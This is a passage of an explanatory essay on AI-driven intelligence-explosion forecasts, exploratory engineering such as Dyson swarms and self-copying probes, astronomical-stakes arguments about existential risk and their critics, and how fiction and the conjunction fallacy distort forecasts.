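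The sun's output is the best-established number in the calculation. It is 2.2 × 10¹³ times the power humanity used in 2015, while 3,000 times a billion is 3 × 10¹², so the estimate is about seven times too low. An error of less than one order of magnitude hardly matters here. But the calculation counts energy rather than chips, so it assumes that someone can manufacture enough processors and collectors to use the energy. The hundredfold rise in AI's share is a guess about what people will want.

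Without rounding, the three estimates add up to 34 orders of magnitude instead of 33. They also have different starting points. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote that the largest training runs of the time used close to 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching the 10²⁹ assumed for GPT-6 takes three orders of magnitude more computing, much of which would come from the better and more numerous chips that the hardware estimates already include. The total remaining after GPT-6 could therefore be as low as 31 orders of magnitude.

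The uncertainty in software is much larger than these corrections. If each FLOP takes 10 to 1,000 erasures, AI's share of energy stays the same or grows a hundredfold, and software has 5 to 21 orders of magnitude of improvement left, the total is about 22 to 42 orders of magnitude. Software accounts for 16 of the 20 orders of magnitude in that range.

### The distance and the time it takes

Davidson and Houlden note that the effective compute used in AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so their 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of software improvement equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

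Most of Forethought's total depends on hardware, which grows more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the 20 orders of magnitude for chips and chip production would take 39 years. The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* projects that the largest training systems will grow only 1.4-fold a year once companies can't raise their spending. The same 20 orders of magnitude would then take about 137 years.

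People who expect much faster progress think AI will raise the growth rate itself. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways this could happen. AI might improve only software, which would allow about 13 orders of magnitude of progress; software and chip designs, which would allow 19; or software, chip designs and chip factories, which would allow 24 to 33. Improving software alone could be the fastest, because it doesn't require building new hardware.

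### When feedback accelerates

Eth and Davidson explain the software loop with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month on a fixed amount of hardware. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months, and if the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing. But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and in the model infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

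The outcome depends on whether the work per doubling grows faster or slower than the number of researchers. Economists express this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling after AI takes over research lasts one month, and it ignores any ceiling.

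| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 91 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Even with r at 0.7, software would improve 32-fold in less than a year. The value of r matters much more over a longer period.

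The distance to the ceiling also affects how long the acceleration lasts, but a distant ceiling is not enough to make it long. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. The acceleration ends when r drops to 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance, where r₀ is the starting value. With their median r₀ of 1.2, that fraction is one sixth, so if software has 13 orders of magnitude left, the acceleration lasts for about two of them. With an r₀ of 3.6, the top of their range, it would last for more than nine.

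### Evidence on the feedback

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast the research behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected several estimates, most of them by Epoch AI. The central values were 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning by trial and error, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The image-recognition estimate, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, is the most relevant to current AI. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to allow for improvements that these studies left out, such as better use of a model after training, and guessed that r was between 1 and 4.

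All these estimates come from periods when computing power was growing. Researchers need it for experiments as well as for training, and in 2024 experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing. If computing power stopped growing while thousands of AI researchers produced ideas, most of those ideas might have to wait to be tested. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that their reply is weaker if useful experiments grow along with the best models.

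After accounting for limited computing, Davidson and Houlden estimated that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after AI takes over the research. They also estimated a 60% chance that more than three years of ordinary AI progress would then happen in one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten would. These figures assume that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes a similar forecast, a 65% chance of acceleration through software alone that would last for two or three orders of magnitude.

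Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, wrote the condition in a form that also applies while people still do much of the work:

(gₐ / gᵣ) × C × R > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it plays the same role as r. C is how strongly a more efficient algorithm raises a model's capability, and R is how strongly a more capable model raises research effort.

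They assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the first term is 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. C is then about 6.5, so R has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least about 15% more productive.

They then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. The staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

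This is the most direct test so far, but its result depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. Using tenfold instead of threefold growth lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% a point. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average would hide. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point. In a summary of the paper for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

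The laboratories' own measurements show that AI is doing more of the research, but most of them track activity rather than results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending on this scale suggests that OpenAI finds the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much faster the models improve.

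Anthropic came closer to measuring research judgement by comparing its staff's decisions about AI research with Claude's. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Tests of complete projects are less encouraging. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a contest in which volunteers train a small language model as quickly as they can. The volunteers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they contributed little.

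The volunteers had probably already found the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples, and note that the agents have so far picked only the low-hanging ones. On this view, agents could cause a burst of progress that ends when the easy gains run out. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar example of a task that requires running two algorithms, each of which uses half of the total compute. If AI improves only one of them, the whole task can never become more than twice as efficient.

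They also think AI may become much better at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, without improving much at anything else. Forethought replies that a good learning method usually works on other kinds of problems too. The transformer, the design behind most language models, was built for text but also works for images and sound, and the brain evolved for hunting but can learn string theory. These examples make such transfer plausible, but a system might speed up AI research by improving test scores without finding a better way to learn.

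### How hard the machines are to build

Even if software improved a millionfold in a year, somebody would still have to build the power stations, factories and solar collectors that account for most of the 33 orders of magnitude. Cotra has argued that superhuman AIs would probably invent molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds the expected speed-up in AI research plausible, but criticises forecasters for modelling how capable the AIs would be without modelling how hard such technologies are to develop.

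Economic growth forecasts don't show which technologies are possible. Even if we knew that advanced AI would multiply the world's output by 100, we still wouldn't know whether people could upload their brains or travel to other stars. Biological comparisons are also weak evidence of how fast industry could grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days, so physical things can reproduce that quickly, but nobody knows whether factories could.

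Exploratory engineering is more useful here because it starts with a specific machine. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the speed a rocket gains,

v = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at launch and m₁ its mass after burning the fuel. To escape the Earth's gravity a rocket needs about 11.2 kilometres per second. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.5, so 12 kilograms at launch are enough for each kilogram that escapes. With an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, typical of gunpowder rockets, it would take about 73,000 kilograms. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which kind of fuel would work 41 years before any rocket reached space.

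The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed geostationary communications satellites about 19 years before the first one was launched. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same place. From there it can reach about 160 degrees of longitude along the equator. Clarke proposed three satellites because two would leave a gap.

Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) applied the method at a cosmic scale. According to Epoch AI, they took a 1980s design for a probe that builds copies of itself, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. They argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe.

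The sun's energy output makes this more plausible. The sun gives off about 8 × 10³⁰ joules in six hours. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to half the speed of light takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules, so six hours of sunlight could launch nearly 600 billion probes if no energy were lost. But this arithmetic doesn't show that anyone can build a one-tonne machine that survives the journey, slows down and reproduces itself from local rock. The argument depends on the probe design, and it would fail if the copying process were flawed, however much energy was available.

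Damon Binder has combined this approach with an assumption about AI. He designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size on a scale of weeks. If the system puts all its energy into building more of itself, the doubling time is

t = (E / P) ln 2

where E is the energy needed to build one unit and P is the power it produces. Suppose a square metre of panel produces an average of 40 watts. If building it and everything that supports it takes 100 million joules, the system doubles every 20 days. If it takes 2 billion, it doubles every 13 months. It takes about 44 doublings to get from humanity's power use in 2015 to the sun's full output. That would be two and a half years at the faster rate and nearly 50 at the slower one, and most of those doublings would have to happen in space, with different equipment. The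 forecast therefore depends more on the energy cost of a panel, its frame and the factory that makes it than on how clever the robots are.

Epoch AI proposes defining a technology precisely, stating assumptions about the AIs, and estimating the time or resources they would need. The assumptions could include that each AI matches a good remote worker and runs on one current AI chip. They could also specify how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. Varying these assumptions would show which ones matter. Suppose a project would take people 20 years of thinking and 10 years of building and testing. AIs that think 100 times faster but build and test no faster would need 10.2 years, and thinking 1,000 times faster would save only about two more months.

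Epoch AI respond to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do by arguing that forecasters can start by considering weaker AIs. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The method is less informative if the expert-level AIs would fail, because smarter ones might still succeed. Epoch AI think that result would still be useful, since it would identify the ability on which the disagreement depends.

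They acknowledge that they chose Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to illustrate their point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Two hand-picked successes can't give a success rate. Both men also worked on problems where a short calculation with known physics settled the main doubt. For a self-copying probe or a Dyson swarm, much of the doubt is about manufacturing and repair, which no equation as simple as Tsiolkovsky's covers.

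## From the size of the future to present priorities

If engineers can eventually build Dyson swarms and self-copying probes, our descendants could use the energy of most stars within reach. Some philosophers conclude that preventing human extinction matters far more than almost anything else people could do today. They multiply the number of people who could live in the future by how much we can raise the chance that those people will exist.

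### From stars to lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives humanity loses by settling the stars later than it could. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain 10¹³ stars, and imagined one planet-sized computer for each:

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ brains

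If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He also estimated that with 10¹⁰ ordinary humans around each star instead of simulated people, each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more. A delay loses a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the settled civilisation would last L years, and each year is worth about the same, then cutting the risk of never getting there by Δ is worth a delay of at least

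d = Δ × L

Galaxies last for billions of years. With L at one billion, reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, to minimise existential risk. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that later writers often use his phrase for the value lost through extinction, although he coined it for the value lost through delay.

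In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the count to every star that probes could reach before the expansion of the universe puts it out of range. Pablo (2022), another entry on the forum, gives Bostrom's estimate as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. If a tenth of them have a habitable planet, and each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, there would be an average of 10¹⁵ century-long lives per star, or up to 10³⁵ in all.

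The figure for digital people is much larger. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces the passage. In it, each star has a Dyson sphere and computers running close to Landauer's limit, which at room temperature means about 10⁴⁷ operations per second per star. A typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, so 10²⁰ stars would provide 10⁸⁵ operations. Emulating a person for 100 years takes about 10²⁷ operations, so the total is 10⁵⁸ lives.

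Bostrom calls this a lower bound because it leaves out reversible computing and other ways to get more computation from the same stars. But the estimate assumes that no aliens interfere, that our descendants want to use the stars for this purpose, and that the emulated people are conscious and happy. It also assumes that each brain takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 10²⁵, the highest of the emulation estimates, the total falls to about 3 × 10⁵⁰ lives. If Searle is right that running a program is not enough to produce consciousness, the number of conscious emulated people falls to zero, and only the 10³⁵ biological lives remain.

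These figures also count everyone who could exist, but decisions should use the expected number of people. Newberry (2021) made this distinction in *How many lives does the future hold?* and tried to estimate the expected number. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, as mammal species typically do, with 11 billion lives per century, the future holds about 10¹⁴ lives. Giving some weight to space settlement and digital people raised the expected number to about 10³⁰. For Earth alone, Bostrom used 10¹⁶ in a 2013 paper, which corresponds to a population of a billion for a billion years.

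### Multiplying by a small probability

If N is the expected number of future lives, and some action reduces the chance of extinction by Δp, the expected gain is

Δp × N

Suppose a government must choose between two programmes. The first is certain to save 7 billion of the 8 billion people now alive from a fatal disease, though the survivors would rebuild with or without it. The second reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The table shows what the second programme is worth on each estimate.

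| Estimate of future lives | N | Expected lives from a one-in-a-billion reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry, Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 100,000 |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10¹⁶ | 10 million |
| Newberry, all scenarios | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ |
| *Superintelligence*, biological people | 10³⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| *Superintelligence*, emulated people | 10⁵⁸ | 10⁴⁹ |

In the last three rows, the second programme beats saving nearly everyone alive by a factor of more than 100 billion. In the first two, the disease programme does far better. So the claim that a tiny reduction in risk outweighs any present good depends on people leaving Earth. Moderate doubt about the largest figure doesn't change the result. Someone who saw only one chance in a trillion that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ lives would still expect the second programme to save 10³⁷ lives.

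### Fanaticism

Many people think something has gone wrong when a one-in-a-billion chance outweighs 7 billion lives. Philosophers call the view that accepts such trades fanaticism. On this view, for any good outcome, however large, some tiny chance of an even larger one is better.

The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says he will use magic powers to save an unimaginable number of people if you pay. You don't believe him, but your credence isn't exactly zero, so he can always name a number large enough that paying him maximizes expected value.

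The economist Robin Hanson suggested that your credence should fall as the claimed number grows. If a universe contains N people, at most one of them can have sole control over everyone else's fate, so the chance that you are that person should be roughly proportional to 1/N. Multiplying that chance by N then gives a modest expected value no matter what number the mugger names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, objected that a person who reasons this way might never believe in such an opportunity, even if the mugger opened a fiery portal in the sky to prove his powers.

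Other solutions have drawbacks too. You could ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a billion. But if ten billion people each do something that has a one-in-ten-billion chance of killing somebody, one person dies on average, even though each of them would have ignored the risk. Or you could put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Then the value of saving a life would depend on how many good lives there have been elsewhere, so your decision could depend on how well people lived in ancient India.

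The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson used problems like these to defend fanaticism. A 90% chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one life for certain. An 81% chance of saving 100 seems better still, and each further step reduces the chance of success by a tenth and multiplies the number of lives by ten. After 197 steps, the chance is below one in a billion and the number of lives is 10¹⁹⁷. Anyone who prefers saving the one life for certain to this last gamble must either reject one of the steps, although no step looks very different from the one before, or accept circular preferences.

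Wilkinson's other argument is that someone who rejects fanaticism may prefer the safe option now, yet know that they would prefer the gamble whatever historians discovered about the ancient Indus Valley. That seems irrational, because they could skip the research and switch at once. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded. He shows that the general principle behind the argument, that you should already prefer what you know you would prefer after learning more, is inconsistent with fanaticism itself. A restricted version of the principle does support fanaticism, so the argument is unstable, and he thinks every consistent view of the matter is strange.

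The steps argument seems stronger to me than the one about India, but it doesn't show that a mugger deserves five dollars, since it leaves open how likely his story is. The charge of fanaticism also applies to less of the case for reducing extinction risk than critics sometimes suggest. Most of the expert estimates that Newberry collected put the risk over the next hundred years between 1% and 20%. If a large international effort could reduce it by one percentage point, preventing 80 million expected deaths among people now alive would be reason enough to act, without relying on tiny probabilities. The objection matters when a single donor or small project claims a share of 10⁵⁸ lives.

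### Thorstad's objections to the numbers

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that even people who accept expected value reasoning have used the wrong inputs. He begins with Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, which counts only life on Earth. Bostrom wrote that, given this figure, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

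Thorstad's first objection is that this reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. To reduce the total risk by that much, humanity must have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the whole period:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸

where r is the average risk per century. That requires r to be below about 1.8 in a million. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six, about 90,000 times higher. Making one century slightly safer doesn't achieve a reduction that sounds tiny but applies to ten million of them.

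His second objection is that people forget the risks that come later. If every century has the same risk r and contains v lives, cutting this century's risk by δ is worth

δ × v / r

With 11 billion lives per century and a constant risk of one in six, the one-in-a-billion reduction is worth 66 lives. The formula also implies that the more dangerous someone thinks the future will always be, the less they gain by getting through this century, because something else will probably kill everybody soon afterwards.

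Third, the large figures depend on the assumption that populations grow to fill the available space. Birth rates in many countries are already too low to keep the population steady. If every generation were 10% smaller than the last, all future generations together would be only ten times the size of the first.

Defenders of the astronomical figures can answer the second objection by arguing that the danger is temporary. If the risk after this century falls to one in ten million per century, the formula again gives Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives. Space settlement makes such a fall more plausible, since a war or plague on one planet can't kill people on thousands of others. But a hostile superintelligence could follow people to other planets, and a drop from one in six to one in ten million needs a separate argument. Thorstad's criticism shows that the case for astronomical stakes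 rests heavily on the premise that risk will fall this steeply, and that estimates of high risk don't support that premise.

### If most people in our position are simulated

Simulated people usually can't affect a future that lasts billions of years, because their world probably ends much sooner. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, worked out how much this weakens the case for focusing on the far future. He compared actions that help beings alive now, such as replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there, with actions meant to change the far future, such as spreading the idea that it is wrong to simulate whole ecosystems that contain suffering animals.

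Let L be the expected value of the long-term action and S that of the short-term one. Tomasik gets

L / S = T × D / (E/N + F)

- E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the next century or two.
- N is the amount that an average civilisation's computers will eventually contain.
- F is the share of N that goes into detailed simulations of planets at our stage of history.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future experience, since some digital minds may feel things much more intensely.
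- D is a discount because the far future is harder to influence.

He guesses that T is 10⁴, D is 10⁻³ and E/N is perhaps 10⁻³⁰. If nobody ever simulates planets like ours, F is zero and the long-term action is 10³¹ times better. If F is one in a million, the long-term action is only 10⁷ times better, a drop of 24 orders of magnitude.

A larger future no longer increases the ratio much, because it contains proportionally more simulated Earths. When N grows a thousandfold, the stakes for people on the real Earth grow a thousandfold, but the chance of being one of them falls by about the same factor. Hanson's proposal about the mugger has the same effect, but Tomasik gets it by counting simulations, without adding a special rule.

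By Tomasik's own guesses, short-term help is worse than work on the far future by a factor of ten million, and he doesn't claim otherwise. But he chose some of those guesses to be generous to the far future. If future minds feel no more intensely than we do (T = 1) and one hundredth of future computing goes into simulating planets like ours, L/S is 0.1 and the gravel is the better choice.

Tomasik's result depends on how you think about your own copies. If you regard yourself as one particular person, a 1% credence that nobody runs such simulations restores nearly all of the original advantage, since your long-term actions would then be about 10²⁹ times better in expectation. He replies that all your copies will make the same decision, so you should add up its effects across all of them. Where there are many simulated copies, a kind act happens many times over, and this makes up for the chance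 that there are none. Readers who don't accept that way of counting can keep most of the astronomical stakes.

### Whether this century is special

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of 2021 essays that this could be the most important century in history. He estimated roughly a 50% chance that AI able to automate scientific research would arrive by 2060, and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He thought such AI could quickly lead to a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and stays stable for billions of years. Whoever shapes that transition would then influence nearly everything that follows. Thorstad's opponents need roughly this premise, that danger is great now and will be very low afterwards.

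The philosopher William MacAskill objects that living in the most important century would be a remarkable coincidence. If humanity has ten million centuries ahead, and each is equally likely to be the most important, ours has a one in ten million chance. Raising that to 10% would take evidence about a million times more likely to appear if ours is the most important century than if it isn't. Arguments about AI are not that strong, and people in many earlier periods also believed they lived at a turning point.

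Karnofsky answers that we already know our period is unusual. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support more than today's whole economy. Growth at anything like the recent rate can therefore last at most a hundred centuries. If the most important century must fall in this short period of rapid change, the starting odds that it is ours are about one in a hundred, and the evidence needs to be only 11 times more likely if it is ours than if it isn't.

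I think this answer explains most of the coincidence, though it assumes that rapid growth and lasting influence go together. The simulation argument complicates it. Tomasik expects simulators to be particularly interested in planets that are about to settle space, because so much depends on what happens then. People in those simulations would also see signs that they live at such a moment. Stronger evidence for Karnofsky's claim therefore gives us more reason to suspect that our influence over the galaxy is an illusion.

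### Whose good counts

All the astronomical figures include people who will exist only if we act in a certain way. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, so failing to create a happy person harms nobody. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who held this view should care about extinction mainly because it would take about 40 years from each person alive, but should also want technology to advance quickly if that could keep those people alive long enough to enjoy the results.

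In Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he developed that second thought. The working paper considers only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, they have an average of about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everybody, it increases life expectancy when

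(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can make the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom lets the risk start at p₀ and fall at a steady rate r. With death rates of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table shows the formula's results for his two death rates, 1/40 and 1/1,400.

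| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

For people who also count everyone who might live later, the same facts justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and each year's delay loses only a billionth of the future's value. People who count future lives should then wait about 160 years, while those who count only people now alive should wait eight months. If humanity also has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from other causes, the longer wait falls to about 29 years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these two kinds of risk and was surprised how easily a few per cent of AI risk could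 be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried that selfish people should accept even more risk.

Bostrom's more detailed models discount future years, or treat a second 700 years of life as worth less than the first, and both changes usually lengthen the wait. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work into secret military programmes, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

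People alive today don't all have the same interests. With the risk at 20% and falling by 10% a year, the best wait under the formula is four years for somebody with 60 years left to live and zero for somebody with five. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give 1,400 years each to the remaining 3% would therefore pass the life-expectancy test, because it would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Most people would call that mass murder, and few would think the survivors' long lives justified it. Spreading the same risk equally over everybody is fairer, but nobody has asked the 8 billion people whether they accept it.

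Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an interview that Futurism reported, the journalist Steven Levy told Bostrom that there is a big difference between everybody dying eventually and everybody dying with no one born afterwards. Bostrom replied that he had always been very concerned about that, but that in this paper he was asking what would be best for people who exist now. When he posted the paper online, he wrote that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but that this work "might never get done".

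## How fiction and speculative essays reach AI research and business

Far more people have encountered superintelligent machines in films and novels than in papers like Bostrom's. When Yudkowsky tried to explain advanced AI, he found that the first reply was a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. He and Bostrom both worried about how such comparisons affect people's judgement. Since then, the language of science fiction has appeared in company announcements and in the text used to train AI systems.

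### Treating a story as an observation

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes how people treat fiction as evidence. People who hear about very capable AI ask whether it led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a historical case, though hardly anybody thinks it is a prophecy. Someone who has seen three zebras forms a general idea of zebras. In the same way, someone who has watched the Borg, the half-machine people in *Star Trek*, may expect anybody with a brain implant to be cold and walk heavily.

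A storyteller also has to choose one course of events and can't spread probability over several, as a forecaster must. Yudkowsky makes fun of the idea of a story that tries to, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%.

He uses bits of evidence to measure how much of the search a person skips by starting from a story. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so picking out one among 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) takes 100 bits. His example is *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules. Ninety-eight bits would only narrow the field to four candidates, of which the capsules might be one. A person who opens the discussion by asking whether AI will put us in capsules has skipped that search. The number 100 is an illustration, since nobody has counted the possible futures, but his point that most of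 the evidence is needed to find the few candidates worth considering doesn't depend on it.

Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake of treating fiction as evidence. Someone suggested that brain-computer links would add little to intelligence, citing an advanced traveller in a Vernor Vinge novel who didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that the character was invented, and that the passage was evidence only of what Vinge had decided to write.

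Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, suggested a more specific distortion, which he called good-story bias. If our sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels, we will overrate the futures that make good stories, because they feel familiar. He pointed out that films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no successor, although this may be much more likely than heroes driving off an army of robots. His remedy was to treat dull possibilities as more likely and exciting ones as less likely. He offered all this as a supposition, and he described the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous.

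A claim is not false just because it has appeared in a story. The general idea behind Dyson's shell came from 1930s science fiction, and Dyson learned something from it by calculating masses and temperatures. Reading about a machine in a novel should not much change how plausible you find it, unless the novelist knew something you don't.

### Why details make a forecast more convincing

The probability that two claims are both true can't be higher than the probability of either one alone, but psychologists have found that people often judge it to be higher. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

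In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students a description of Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The description fits a feminist, so adding that detail makes it easier to believe that Linda is a bank teller.

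The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman reworded the first option as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57% still rated the conjunction higher. When they offered $10 for a correct bet, 56% made the error. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% did. Practising doctors did no better than the undergraduates on questions about symptoms, breaking the rule 91% of the time.

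The experiment closest to the subject of cosmic futures took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Participants judged the longer story more than three times as likely because it supplied a cause. As Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, nobody in the first group could have read the question as "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one version. He then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

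People make the error less often when a question asks for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had one at all. When they asked for a number out of 100 men instead, about 25% did. Picturing a hundred possible futures and counting how many contain each event is therefore a simple safeguard for anyone reading a scenario.

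The arithmetic is unforgiving for long stories. If a scenario needs n steps, and each has probability p given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has probability

pⁿ

If a story requires ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds each step likely may well think the whole story is likely.

| Probability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
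|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

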